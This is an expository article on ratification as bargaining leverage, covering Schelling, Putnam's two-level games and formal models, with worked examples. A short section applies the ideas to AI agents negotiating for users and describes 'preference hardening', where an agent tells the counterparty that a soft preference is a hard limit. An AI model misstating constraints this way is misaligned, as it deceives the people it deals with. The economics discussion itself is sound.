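# Ratification as bargaining leverage, from two-level games to AI negotiators

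## How a need for approval at home can help a negotiator

The Schelling conjecture is the claim that a negotiator can get better terms because somebody else has to approve the deal. Many deals need such approval. Trade ministers sign agreements that a parliament then votes on, union officials take a wage offer back to the members, and a company's buyer may need the board's consent before a contract binds anyone. The *negotiator* is whoever bargains at the table for someone else. The *counterparty* is the side across the table, including any people behind its own negotiator. The *ratifier* is the person or body whose approval a deal needs before it binds. A *ratification constraint* is the need for approval from a ratifier who can refuse it.

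When a deal needs approval at home, a counterparty who wants the deal has to satisfy the ratifier as well as the negotiator. This can help the negotiator, because the ratifier may want more than the negotiator would have settled for. The requirement also slows the talks, and the ratifier may reject a deal that took months to make.

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea in the 1950s, and the political scientist Robert Putnam developed it into a general account of diplomacy in 1988. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys credits the idea's name to work by Helen Milner in 1997.

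### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studies the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other, and sets aside the search for changes that benefit both. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to the only interested buyer, and the owner would accept as little as $16,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. Whatever price in that range the buyer insists on, he would pay a little more rather than lose the house, and the owner knows it. Likewise, the owner would accept a little less than whatever he insists on, and the buyer knows it. Nothing in the situation determines the price, so it is settled when one of them makes the last concession because he believes the other will not.

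Schelling argues that the buyer can win by making it true that he will not pay more than $16,000. He could do this by making the house less valuable to himself, for example by moving the nearby business that makes him want it, but he would gain nothing by paying $16,000 for a house worth only $16,000 to him. A better way is to make a public, enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000 to him, so the owner can see that he would walk away. When Schelling says that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", he means that the buyer can gain by giving up his freedom to give in.

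Schelling admits that the bet is artificial, and some of his more lifelike examples involve people with limited authority. If the buyer works for a board of directors who have authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, he is in the same strong position without any bet. Union officials who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 stir up the members until management can see that the officials would lose control of the union, or their jobs, if they settled for less. If the executive branch of the United States government is free to make the best arrangement it can, it may end up conceding because its negotiating partners believe it would rather concede than end the talks. But if Congress has fixed the executive's position by law, and evidently will not reconvene in time to change the law, the executive has a firm position that its partners can see.

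In that example Congress acts before the talks and takes no further part. Humphreys describes the law as an inanimate constraint and extends the reasoning to a third party whose support the negotiator still has to win. The extension is natural, but people can lobby a legislature or offer it side-payments, which they can't do with a law. Schelling noticed a version of this problem in his own bet. The third party collects nothing if the buyer sticks at $16,000, so the owner of the house can offer him a small sum to call the bet off. The bet has then only moved the haggling to another person, and it helps the buyer to the extent that this person is hard to reach or has little reason to yield.

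He also warned that the other side has to know about the commitment and believe in it, and that often neither side can tell quite how strong it is. Both sides may be able to use the tactic, though seldom equally well. For example, a democratic government and a totalitarian one may differ in their ability to commit themselves through public opinion. A negotiator may also commit to a position that the other side cannot accept, and then the talks break down.

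### Two tables at once

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a *two-level game*. A national leader sits at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with domestic legislators, party figures, government agencies and interest groups. Putnam calls the bargaining between negotiators Level I, and the discussion within each side about whether to approve the result Level II. In practice the two levels overlap. Negotiators sound out people at home before and during the talks, and an expected refusal can end the talks without any vote.

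Ratification here covers both the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate and informal power to block a deal. If the unions in a debtor country refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government agreed with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has failed in Putnam's sense. His one formal rule is that Level II must vote for or against the deal as negotiated. Amending the deal counts as rejecting it unless the other side accepts the change. The ratifier therefore has to compare the deal with the *no-deal outcome*, which is what each party has if no agreement goes through, and not with a better deal it can imagine.

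The *win-set* is the set of all Level I deals that would pass such a vote. Putnam argues that large and small win-sets each have an advantage.

A larger win-set makes agreement more likely, because any deal has to lie inside both sides' win-sets and large sets are more likely to overlap. In the long talks between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, one side or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. Putnam writes that war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the win-sets did not overlap at all. Small win-sets also raise the risk of what he calls involuntary defection, where a negotiator signs in good faith and the ratifier then rejects the deal.

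A smaller win-set can get a negotiator better terms, because the negotiator can say "I could never get it accepted at home". During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. President Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten ratification. These warnings are good evidence that negotiators use the argument but weaker evidence that it works, since nobody knows what terms the Americans would have got if they hadn't needed the Senate's approval.

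Putnam credits the second claim to Schelling, and *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) credits Putnam with reviving interest in it. Later writers usually state it in terms of hawks and doves. A *hawkish* ratifier demands more from the counterparty than the negotiator would, and a *dovish* one would settle for less. *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff 1997) examines a version in which the negotiator points to a hawkish legislature to extract greater concessions from the foreign country. In the paper's model without elections, this tactic works only when the legislature is not too hawkish.

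Putnam first explains the size of a win-set by what people at home want and how much a failed negotiation would hurt them. The less they lose from having no deal, the fewer deals they will approve. A family with two wages, for example, should be readier to strike than a family with one. On some issues, such as the Panama Canal, everybody at home wants the same thing and they differ only in how much they would risk to get it. The negotiator can then use the hawks as an implicit threat. Other issues divide people about the goal itself. In 1919, some American opponents of the Versailles Treaty thought it punished the losers of the war too severely, while others thought it let them off too lightly. A tougher treaty would have gained some votes and lost others, so the hawks are much less useful as a threat in that kind of case.

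A two-thirds requirement for ratification almost certainly leaves a smaller win-set than a simple majority does. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups dividing a fixed surplus and find that a group's total share rises with the size of the majority it requires for its own approval. Putnam concludes that an entrenched dictatorship's diplomats cannot credibly claim that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal, because the dictatorship can ratify whatever it likes.

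The last influence is what the negotiators themselves do. They can shrink their own win-set by rallying the public behind a demand, but the public may still hold to it when the negotiators need to compromise. They can enlarge their win-set with favours, as the Carter White House did when it offered public works projects to wavering senators. Each negotiator also wants the other side's win-set to be as large as possible. This is one reason foreign officials spend time on Capitol Hill, just as the owner of Schelling's house went to see the third party.

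### Dividing 100

In a simple example, two sides have 100 units to divide, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Without a ratifier, they would split the units 50/50. Now one side has a ratifier who votes once, and everybody knows the smallest share the ratifier would accept.

If the ratifier refuses anything under 40, the negotiators still settle on 50 and the ratifier approves, so the approval requirement doesn't affect the outcome.

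If the ratifier refuses any share under 60 out of 100, an even split cannot pass. The counterparty knows this, so it accepts 40 rather than get nothing, and the negotiator gets 60 instead of 50.

Now suppose the counterparty needs at least 45, perhaps because it could get that much elsewhere. It will leave the constrained side at most 55, but the ratifier wants 60, so there is no deal. The constrained side gets nothing, when it would have had 50 without its ratifier.

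More generally, write *r* for the ratifier's minimum and *c* for the counterparty's, with *c* no higher than 50. A deal that gives the constrained side *x* goes through only if *r* ≤ *x* ≤ 100 − *c*. The constrained side gets 50 when *r* is 50 or less, it gets *r* when *r* is between 50 and 100 − *c*, and nothing when *r* is higher. With *c* at 45, the best ratifier for the constrained side insists on exactly 55. If the ratifier insists on 56, there is no deal and the constrained side gets nothing. Putnam makes the same point with a diagram in which one side's win-set shrinks in two steps. The first step removes the deals that this side likes least, and the second leaves no overlap with the other side's win-set.

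The example's result depends on several simplifications. The split stops at 60 because the ratifier only rules deals out, and nothing gives the negotiator a reason to hold out for 61. With a single quantity to divide, the ratifier also rules out only bad deals. Humphreys warns that when there are several issues, a small win-set may exclude good deals too, and could then hurt the negotiator instead of helping. He also objects to the single vote, because a rejection often reopens the talks. A ratifier with enough *patience*, who loses little by waiting another round, might therefore turn down a 50 that is plainly better than nothing.

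The 60/40 case leaves open why a ratifier would refuse 50 when the alternative is nothing. In a single up-or-down vote, a ratifier who gains and loses exactly what the negotiator does would approve any positive amount, so the minimum of 60 needs another explanation. Perhaps the ratifier suffers less from a failure than the side as a whole does, like a senator whose voters dislike the treaty anyway, or has made a public promise that would be harmful to break. A counterparty who cannot see any such reason has grounds to doubt that the ratifier would refuse.

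### Other reasons for holding out

A side that demands 60 may have no ratifier behind the demand at all. It may simply have a good no-deal outcome, such as another partner who would give it 60. The split comes out the same, and the difference shows only when the talks fail: the side with another partner still gets its 60, while the side with nothing but a stern ratifier gets zero. (The two can overlap. A ratifier who thinks that no deal would be fine has a small win-set for exactly that reason.)

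The negotiator may also be bluffing, claiming that the ratifier requires 60 when it would accept 50. Putnam sees a clear incentive for this, because negotiators gain by understating their win-sets and usually know their own domestic politics better than the counterparty does. But Schelling observes that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one. A negotiator with a real constraint can, for instance, put a trial agreement to the vote and let it fail. The counterparty can bluff too, by pretending to doubt that the ratifier will approve and asking for a better offer to cover the risk. So the negotiator would like the counterparty to believe in what Putnam calls a "kinky" win-set, in which the deal on the table is certain to pass but one slightly worse for the negotiator's side would probably fail.

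Plain stubbornness is also different from needing approval. A buyer who has resolved to pay no more than $16,000 can change his mind at the table, but if his board has to approve the price, changing his mind doesn't change the board's answer. Stubborn negotiators still affect outcomes, because a deal that the negotiator will not sign never reaches the ratifier. Putnam's example is President Wilson in 1919. Perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and Britain and France could accept those reservations, but Wilson would not. A leader's own toughness can also help. *In the shadow of elections* (2023) presents a model in which a hawkish leader is better placed than a dovish one to reopen a deal once an election is over, because the other side believes a hawk's threat to leave the talks but would not believe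 a dove's. That leverage comes from the leader's own preferences and would exist without any ratifier.

### An AI agent at the table and a human who approves

The same roles appear when a person sends an AI agent to bargain. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had large language model agents negotiate over things like the price of a used car. The user's agent trades offers with the other side's agent and can consult the user privately. When the agent accepts an offer, the user has to consent before the deal closes. If the user refuses, the bargaining continues, and if the turns run out before a deal closes, both sides get nothing.

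In Putnam's terms, the agent is the negotiator at Level I and the user is the ratifier at Level II. The win-set is every deal the user would accept, and the payout of zero is the no-deal outcome. *Human approval* is the user's power to accept or refuse the final deal. A *coded limit*, meaning a minimum or maximum written into the agent's instructions or software, is closer to the price that Schelling's board of directors fixed before going home. An agent can also present its user's soft preference to the counterparty as a hard constraint, which Pan and colleagues call *preference hardening*. If the user would rather not pay more than $16,000 and the agent tells the seller that it cannot go higher, the agent is understating its win-set, as Putnam expects diplomats to do.

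An AI agent's user is an imperfect match for a parliament ratifying a treaty. A parliament can read the treaty and hear several accounts of the talks, while the user never sees the exchange between the agents and depends on what their own agent reports. The user also tells the agent what to ask for, and so acts as both adviser and ratifier. The other agent cannot see this private channel, and it learns about the user's limits mainly from an agent with a reason to exaggerate them. In the 100-unit example, approval changed the split only because the ratifier held out for more than the negotiator would have accepted. But an agent is supposed to want what its user wants. If both would settle for 50, and the counterparty knows it, the user's right to refuse gives the agent no extra leverage in a single vote.

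## When a ratifier improves the terms: the formal models

The argument for the Schelling conjecture has three premises:

1. The ratifier would refuse some deal that the negotiator would have signed.
2. The counterparty still gains from a deal that the ratifier would approve.
3. Whatever the ratifier holds out for is something the negotiator wants too.

If all of these conditions hold and everyone knows it, the counterparty has to improve its offer, and the negotiator benefits. Theorists after Putnam found several ways the argument can fail and at least one way to rescue it. The simplest models assume full information, meaning that everyone knows what everyone else would accept.

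### How a group's voting rule changes the offer

When the ratifier is a group, the deals it refuses depend partly on its voting rule. Haller and Holden's *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (1997) shows that a large group that has to bargain through an agent can win a larger share by requiring a supermajority to ratify. But a minority may then reject a deal that would have benefited the group.

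Requiring more votes to ratify a deal can get a union a better offer, but it can also prevent a deal. Suppose a union has nine members, and the lowest pay rises they would vote for are 1 percent, 2 percent and so on up to 9 percent. If ratification takes five votes, the employer needs to offer only 5 percent. If it takes seven, the employer has to offer 7 percent. But if the employer can't afford more than 6 percent, the seven-vote rule prevents a deal, even though six of the nine members would have voted for 6 percent.

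The threshold also matters when a deal gives different amounts to different members. The University of Utah's account of Sethi and Yoo's paper gives the example of a treaty between the United States and Mexico that needed the votes of 64 of 96 senators. This limited Mexico's ability to play the American states off against each other. With a simple majority, Mexico could have concentrated its concessions on the states of 49 senators and ignored the rest. Sethi and Yoo also find that a higher threshold spreads the gains more equally within the group, and that the group's size doesn't affect its total share. If the group hands its influence over proposals to a smaller committee, its expected share falls.

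Much of the earlier research on voting concluded that unanimity is uniquely bad because it destroys information and so leaves voters worse off. Bond and Eraslan (2007), in *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, show that this conclusion depends on treating the proposal as fixed. In a negotiation, the other side knows the voting rule and chooses its offer accordingly, so a rule that does badly with a fixed proposal may still get voters a better offer.

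Ratification thresholds vary widely in practice. Koenig and Slapin (2004) note that the United Kingdom needed a simple majority in one chamber to approve steps towards European integration, while Germany needed two-thirds majorities in both chambers. Haller and Holden's reasoning implies that the German rule should have given German negotiators some leverage, as long as the deals could still pass.

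### A legislature that asks for too much

Milner and Rosendorff's condition that the legislature must not be "too hawkish" covers two risks. There may be no deal, or there may be a deal that is no longer the one the executive wanted. According to Koenig and Slapin's summary of the result, once the government and the legislature are too far apart, the outcome more closely reflects what the legislature wants.

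Suppose two governments are negotiating over one country's tariff, which stands at 100 and will stay there if the talks fail. The foreign government wants it at 0. The home executive wants it at 40, and if no one else had to approve the deal, the two would settle on 20. The home legislature wants a higher tariff than the executive, and it will approve any tariff at least as close to its preferred level as 100 is.

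| Tariff the legislature prefers | Lowest tariff it approves | Tariff agreed | Distance from the executive's 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no legislature) | – | 20 | 20 |
| 70 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 80 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 90 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

If the legislature prefers 70, the foreign government has to agree to exactly 40, which is the executive's ideal. If it prefers 80, the executive misses its target by as much as it would have with no legislature, but in the other direction. If it prefers 90, the foreign government still signs, since a tariff of 80 is better for it than 100, but the executive would have been better off without a legislature. The legislature produces a tougher deal in every row. Whether it "improves the terms" therefore depends on whose preferences are used to judge them, and the conjecture is usually about the negotiator's.

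Milner and Rosendorff then add an election, which leaves the executive unsure what the legislature will want. In this version, deeper divisions at home make it more likely that ratification fails and that the agreement is more protectionist. They also reduce the executive's influence over the foreign country, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts.

Voters can matter even when they have no vote on the deal. Humphreys describes a 1997 model by Hayes and Smith that has no ratifier, but the electorate can replace the negotiator with someone who then modifies the agreement. The negotiator can use the threat of a tougher successor much as he would use a tough legislature. However, a strong rival at home can hurt him even without changing how he bargains, because he may lose his job. *In the Shadow of Elections* presents a model in which the terms of the deal affect who wins. A foreign power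 offers a deal to the current leader, and voters choose between a dove and a hawk before the second round. The paper's example is Iran, where voters in 2021 elected Ebrahim Raisi, who had campaigned on getting greater sanctions relief in return for reviving the nuclear agreement.

### When the ratifier wants something else

In the tariff example, the executive and the legislature wanted to move the tariff in the same direction, up to a point. A small win-set is more likely to exclude good deals when their aims differ in other ways. Thomas Hammond and Brandon Prins examined the possibilities in a 1999 conference paper. According to Humphreys, they found that "anything can happen" if a ratifier only determines which deals can pass. The ratifier can help or hurt either negotiator, or both. It can also help a weak bargainer in a situation where it would hurt a strong one.

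For example, suppose a legislature will approve only deals that give its country between 50 and 60 out of 100, because it thinks a more lopsided treaty would damage relations with a neighbour. A weak negotiator who would have got 40 now gets 50, while a strong one who would have got 75 gets only 60.

Hug and Koenig (2002), citing Hammond and Prins, suggest that this line of work may partly explain why the case studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a 1993 collection that Putnam co-edited, give little support to the simple version of the two-level hypothesis. If a ratifier's effect depends on the exact preferences of those involved, it should vary across cases in which those preferences differ.

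Some models hide the problem by restricting negotiators to deals along a single line. According to Humphreys, the negotiators then consider only the deals that would have been efficient without a ratifier, although the best deal that can pass may lie off that line. In *Political Regimes and International Trade*, Dai (2002) reexamined a model in which trade barriers were lower between two democracies than between a democracy and an autocracy, and concluded that either pair could have the lower barriers, depending on the decision-makers' preferences.

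The negotiator may also not care what the ratifier wins. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, compares executives who answer to different voters. An executive with a national constituency, such as a directly elected president, benefits from a ratification constraint. An executive whose voters differ from those of the ratifying legislators does worse as those legislators become more demanding. Tarar expects this to happen in minority or coalition governments, where the parties may represent opposing groups.

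In a simplified version with the same 100 units, two executives each bargain with a foreign government, and each would get 50 if no ratification were needed. Both need the approval of legislators whose regions get something worth 60 if there is no deal. A president who counts every gain to the country as her own gets 60 instead of 50. A prime minister whose voters live in other regions has to set aside 60 for the legislators, which leaves 40 to bargain over. If he splits that evenly with the foreign government, his voters get 20 instead of 50. The country as a whole gets 80, so the conjecture holds for the country even though the prime minister does worse.

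Humphreys argues that Tarar's result depends on the leader's preferences and has little to do with the difference between presidents and parliaments. A single member of parliament is enough to produce it. The result also depends on what legislators get if they refuse. If they get nothing, he finds, they have no effect in the parliamentary case.

Mo (1994), in *The Logic of Two-Level Games with Endogenous Domestic Coalitions*, also gives the negotiator different interests from the people at home, and doesn't give all of them a veto. Strong domestic groups can help in this model, because the foreign side gains less from waiting if it may later have to deal with them. But when one domestic group has a veto, its growing demands can do harm. Humphreys instead attributes both effects to the possibility in the model that domestic players will take over the bargaining in a later round. When he sets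 the chance of this to zero, the need for ratification makes no difference.

If a veto can help a negotiator, she might want to create one on purpose. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, asks when a negotiator would give an agent a veto. The negotiator won't do so if the agent's preferences are too far from her own and the foreign country is unsure what her preferences are.

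### A ratifier who can refuse and wait

In most of these models, the ratifier matters only if it would rather have no deal than the deal the negotiators would have reached by themselves. But if a rejection can reopen the talks, as Humphreys points out, the ratifier should compare the deal with what it could get next time.

To find out what difference this makes, he removes the usual reason for refusing. In his model, the ratifier and both negotiators prefer every possible deal to no deal. Delay costs all of them something, and there is no deadline. The bargaining goes like this:

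1. One negotiator proposes a deal, which may cover several issues.
2. The other negotiator accepts or refuses it.
3. If the other negotiator accepts, the deal goes to the ratifier. If the ratifier approves, it takes effect and the bargaining ends.
4. If either of them refuses, everyone waits one round, and the other negotiator makes the next proposal.

The ratifier never makes a proposal. Without her, this is the standard model of alternating offers that the economists Ingolf Ståhl and Ariel Rubinstein developed. Each negotiator offers the deal he likes best among those that the other would rather accept now than wait a round to replace. Adding the ratifier adds a second condition, because she too must prefer the offer to waiting for the next one. Call the counterparty's offer *x* and the negotiator's offer *y*, and write *u*(*x*) for what a deal is worth to someone. The counterparty then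 chooses the *x* it likes best, subject to

*u*(*x*) ≥ *d*₂ · *u*(*y*) for the negotiator, and

*u*(*x*) ≥ *d*ᴿ · *u*(*y*) for the ratifier,

where *d*₂ is the negotiator's patience and *d*ᴿ is the ratifier's. The negotiator chooses *y* in the same way, with the counterparty's patience *d*₁ in place of his own. Humphreys proves that a pair of offers satisfying these conditions always exists. Whoever goes first makes an offer that passes at once, so nobody ever sees the ratifier refuse anything. A clean record of approvals therefore doesn't show that a ratifier had no influence on the terms.

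The ratifier makes no difference if she would accept either original offer now rather than wait a round for the other. Suppose the counterparty's original offer is worth 8 to her and the negotiator's is worth 10. She will refuse the 8 only if her patience is above 0.8, because 0.8 × 10 is 8. If both offers are worth about the same to her, she approves either one, however patient she is.

Humphreys shows that if the ratifier would refuse the counterparty's offer in order to get the negotiator's, the negotiator does strictly better and the counterparty strictly worse, whichever of them proposes first. The counterparty has to raise its offer to satisfy the ratifier. It then expects less from refusing the negotiator's offer, so the negotiator can ask for more on his own turns. That gives the ratifier more to wait for, and the counterparty has to raise its offer again. The increases get smaller,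 and the two offers eventually settle at new levels.

The proof assumes that the original bargaining had pushed each negotiator to the limit of what he would accept, and that he did not get his ideal deal on his own turns.

### From 47 cents to 91

Humphreys's simplest example is the division of a dollar. Let *a* be the negotiator's share when the counterparty makes the offer, and *b* his share when he makes it himself. Without a ratifier, each side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

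*a* = *d*₂*b*

1 − *b* = *d*₁(1 − *a*)

Solving these gives

*a* = *d*₂(1 − *d*₁) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

If both have a patience of 0.9, meaning that a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now, the negotiator gets 0.09/0.19, or about 47 cents, when the other side makes the offer. He gets about 53 cents when he makes the offer himself.

Now add a ratifier with a patience of 0.99 who receives 5 percent of whatever the negotiator wins. If the counterparty offers the negotiator 47 cents, the ratifier's cut is about 2.4 cents. If she refuses, the negotiator can ask for 53 cents in the next round, and her cut would be about 2.6. Waiting costs her only 1 percent of that, so she refuses. The counterparty has to raise *a* until it equals *d*ᴿ*b*, and the negotiator's share becomes

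*a* = *d*ᴿ(1 − *d*₁) / (1 − *d*₁*d*ᴿ).

This is 0.099/0.109, or about 91 cents. The formula no longer includes the negotiator's patience, and the result is the same as if the counterparty had bargained directly with the ratifier. Her share of the 91 cents is less than 5 cents, so he keeps about 86.

A ratifier with a patience of 0.95 would raise the negotiator's share to about 66 cents. A ratifier no more patient than the negotiator wouldn't change the share, because the negotiator would already refuse any offer the ratifier would refuse. A ratifier helps most, in proportion, when the negotiator is impatient and the counterparty is patient. If the negotiator's patience is 0.9 and the counterparty's is 0.99, the negotiator gets only about 8 cents alone, but about 50 cents with a ratifier whose patience is 0.99.

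With a single vote, a user who wanted the same thing as the AI agent gave it no extra leverage. But if the bargaining continues after a refusal, even a user who wants the same thing could improve the terms, provided the user is known to be more patient than the agent.

The effect disappears if the ratifier has no stake in what the negotiator wins. She gets nothing from the 47 cents and would get nothing from the 53, so she has no reason to wait, and the split doesn't change. Humphreys thinks many earlier models found no effect because they assumed that people care only about their own share. He argues that this assumption seldom holds for treaties, since trade policy or a decision to go to war affects everybody in a country.

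In the formula, any nonzero stake has the same effect, whether it is 1 percent or 5, because the percentage appears on both sides of the ratifier's comparison and cancels out. This is hard to believe about real people. With a 1 percent stake, she would be turning down 0.47 of a cent to get 0.53 of a cent later. If saying no caused her trouble or embarrassment worth even a tenth of a cent, she would approve the first offer.

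The calculation also assumes that the ratifier's only income from the deal is her cut of the negotiator's share. If her cut were 5 percent and the counterparty could also pay her directly, it could buy her approval for about a quarter of a cent, and the negotiator's share would be about 48 cents instead of 91. After paying her cut, he would keep 46, slightly less than the 47 he would have had with no ratifier. Humphreys advises a negotiator to promise part of his takings to a patient ratifier, which is good advice only if the counterparty has to give him a better deal to win her approval.

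### Which disagreements help

The same kind of problem also appears without side-payments when a deal covers several issues. The counterparty may be able to please the ratifier with a concession the negotiator doesn't want. In one of Humphreys's examples, this makes both negotiators worse off.

The example has two issues, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The negotiator wants the first issue at 1 and the counterparty wants it at 0, but both want the second at 0. The ratifier wants both issues at 1. The counterparty cares five times as much about the first issue as about the second, and the negotiator cares five times as much about the second as about the first. The negotiator and counterparty are very impatient, each with a patience of 0.4, while the ratifier's patience is 0.99.

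Without a ratifier, each side can propose its ideal deal, because the other would rather accept it than wait and lose 60 percent of the next offer's value. If the counterparty goes first, it sets both issues at 0, which is worth 9 to the negotiator and 10 to the counterparty.

The ratifier values that deal at 8. She would get 9 from the negotiator's ideal deal, which is still worth 8.91 to her after a round's delay, so she would refuse the counterparty's offer. The counterparty gives up as little as it can to satisfy her. It moves the first issue only to 0.13 but the second to 0.42, because it cares less about the second. The negotiator gains a little on the first issue and loses more on the second. The two bargainers' payoffs fall from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7. If the negotiator had gone first, the ratifier would have approved his ideal deal, and requiring her approval would have changed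 nothing.

Humphreys considers this an extreme case. It requires very impatient negotiators and a "pie" that is hard to divide unequally, meaning that every efficient deal leaves both sides fairly well off. An example is a dollar that can be divided efficiently only if each side gets between 40 and 60 cents.

A second example doesn't depend on such impatience. Everyone's patience is 0.95, and the two negotiators disagree about one issue and agree about the other. Humphreys varies the ratifier's ideal deal and calculates how each negotiator does. A negotiator does better with a ratifier who is more extreme than he is on the disputed issue and who shares his view on the other. Disagreement within a camp therefore helps its negotiator only on issues that the two sides dispute.

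Suppose two governments disagree about tariffs, but neither wants strict environmental rules. A legislature that is tougher on tariffs than its own government will help that government. But if the legislature wants strict environmental rules, the foreign government can win its approval by offering stricter rules while conceding less on tariffs. A negotiator can therefore benefit when the other side's ratifier disagrees with both negotiators about an issue, because he can offer the ratifier a concession that doesn't help the other negotiator.

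If the ratifier is extreme enough, only her demands limit the counterparty's offer, because the negotiator would have accepted less. If she is moderate, the offer depends mainly on what the negotiator will accept. No ratifier is too hawkish in this second example, because even the most extreme one prefers any deal to none and will eventually approve something. Milner and Rosendorff's limit applies again when the ratifier prefers no deal to some deals. The legislature that preferred a tariff of 90 would have kept the old tariff of 100 rather than accept anything under 80, however long the foreign government waited.

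## Doubtful vetoes, two constrained sides and failed agreements

We have so far assumed that every negotiator knows what the ratifier would refuse. In practice, the counterparty often has little more than the negotiator's word for it, and the negotiator gains by exaggerating how much the ratifier would refuse.

How much doubt a claimed veto can survive depends on what a refusal would cost the counterparty. Take the 100 units again, which the two negotiators would split evenly if nobody had to approve the deal. The negotiator says that her ratifier will refuse any share under 60. The counterparty thinks this is true with probability *p*, and that otherwise the ratifier would approve 50. There is one vote, and a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. If the counterparty concedes 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it insists on an even split, it keeps 50 with probability 1 − *p*. Conceding is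 better when

40 > 50(1 − *p*),

which means whenever *p* is above 20 percent. The counterparty doesn't have to be convinced, then. A one-in-four chance that the veto is real gets the negotiator her 60, even if she is bluffing.

If the counterparty sees a 10 percent chance that the ratifier really requires 60, it insists on the even split, which is worth 45 to it on average. When the ratifier does require 60, the deal fails, and the negotiator loses the 50 she would have had without a ratifier, even though she told the truth.

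A refusal does less harm to the counterparty if the talks can resume afterwards. It could offer 50 and, if the ratifier says no, raise the offer to 60 a round later. With a patience of 0.9, the 40 it would then keep is worth 36 to it now. The plan is therefore worth 50(1 − *p*) + 36*p*, where *p* is the probability that the veto is real. That beats conceding 60 at once as long as *p* is below about 71 percent, so a counterparty that thinks the veto is probably real may still offer 50 first.

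The test is flawed because a ratifier who would have approved 50 can also refuse it. If she expects her refusal to bring 60 in the next round, and her patience is also 0.9, waiting is worth 54 to her. But if every ratifier refuses the first offer, the counterparty can't learn from a refusal which kind it is dealing with.

### Showing that a veto is real

For Schelling, a commitment works if it is hard to revoke, visible to the other side, and made first. He imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If the buyer is the first to say "$16,000, cross my heart," he wins, because the seller can then only accept that price or lose the sale. If the two bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before receiving the other's, and the sale fails. A bargainer known to be out of reach has an advantage here, because no message can deter him from committing himself.

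Some of his examples are mundane. Trucks carried signs saying the driver had no control over the alarm and lock, and Yale did not let its instructors change a course grade after recording it. Threatening the driver or pleading with the instructor was therefore useless. The buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and gone home for several months likewise cannot offer more.

"I have to ask my boss" sounds like the same thing but is much weaker. A seller who hears it learns that somebody else has to agree, but not what that person would refuse. A buyer with full authority can also say it just as easily. The boss is usually a phone call away, unlike the board, and probably wants about the same deal as the buyer. A seller who expects the boss to demand more can also hold back a concession to offer at that point, so the boss gains only what the seller had already planned to give.

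Timing can also weaken a veto, whether the ratifier is a parliament or a boss. Schelling borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who was last able to prevent an accident. A good commitment leaves that chance with the other side. When Congress attaches a rider to a bill at the end of a session, the president has to accept the rider or lose the bill. Schelling's board did the same to the seller by fixing the price and leaving. But a ratifier who votes after the talks has the last chance herself. The counterparty can make a final offer and let her choose between that and no deal. Her veto is then useful only if she would really choose no deal or can expect a better offer later. A pending vote is therefore different from a law passed in advance, although writers on the Schelling conjecture often treat them together.

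A ratifier's threat to veto is easier to believe when the ratifier has other deals to protect. Schelling notes that a private motorist can't threaten to sue as convincingly as his insurance company can, because the insurer must protect its reputation for later accidents. By the same reasoning, a purchasing director who approves hundreds of similar contracts has a better reason to refuse a high price than someone buying one house.

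A number also holds up better when a principle supports it. Schelling doubts that a union could commit itself firmly to $2.07½ an hour, since $2.02¼ would seem just as good a place to stop. A cost-of-living formula that produces $2.07½ gives the union something to defend. Likewise, "We never pay more than the appraised value" should hold up better than "my boss says $16,000", although the seller can dispute the appraisal. Schelling expects this kind of argument, in which a skilled opponent may reinterpret a commitment so that the side that made it can concede and still claim to have kept its word.

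People's limits are harder to verify than software's might be, because another party could in principle inspect the software's limits, while a manager's private intentions leave no record. Even a public refusal may not last. Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms in 2015, and their government accepted tough terms about a week later.

### When the negotiator is unsure too

Putnam assumed that negotiators usually know their own domestic politics better than the counterparty does. Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, shows that the effect of a domestic constraint depends heavily on who is uncertain about it. If a negotiator knows what her ratifier will accept and only the counterparty is unsure, the constraint may or may not improve her terms, but it doesn't endanger ratification, because she won't sign a deal she knows would fail at home. If she is unsure herself,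 she may sign a deal that her ratifier then rejects. Iida finds that she may still do better on average than she would without the constraint.

That last result seems odd until one looks at it from the counterparty's side. Say the ratifier's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 75, and neither negotiator knows where. A deal that gives the constrained side *x* passes with probability (*x* − 40)/35, so the counterparty expects

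(100 − *x*)(*x* − 40)/35.

The counterparty's expected payoff is only about 14 at an even split, because the ratifier would probably refuse. It peaks at about 26 when *x* = 70, so the counterparty would rather concede 70 than insist on 50. The ratifier rejects one in seven deals at 70, but the constrained side still averages 60, more than the 50 it would have got with no ratifier.

The result changes if the doubt is wider. If the minimum could be anywhere from 0 to 100, the counterparty does best by staying at 50. Half the deals then fail and each side averages 25, so neither gains from the ratifier.

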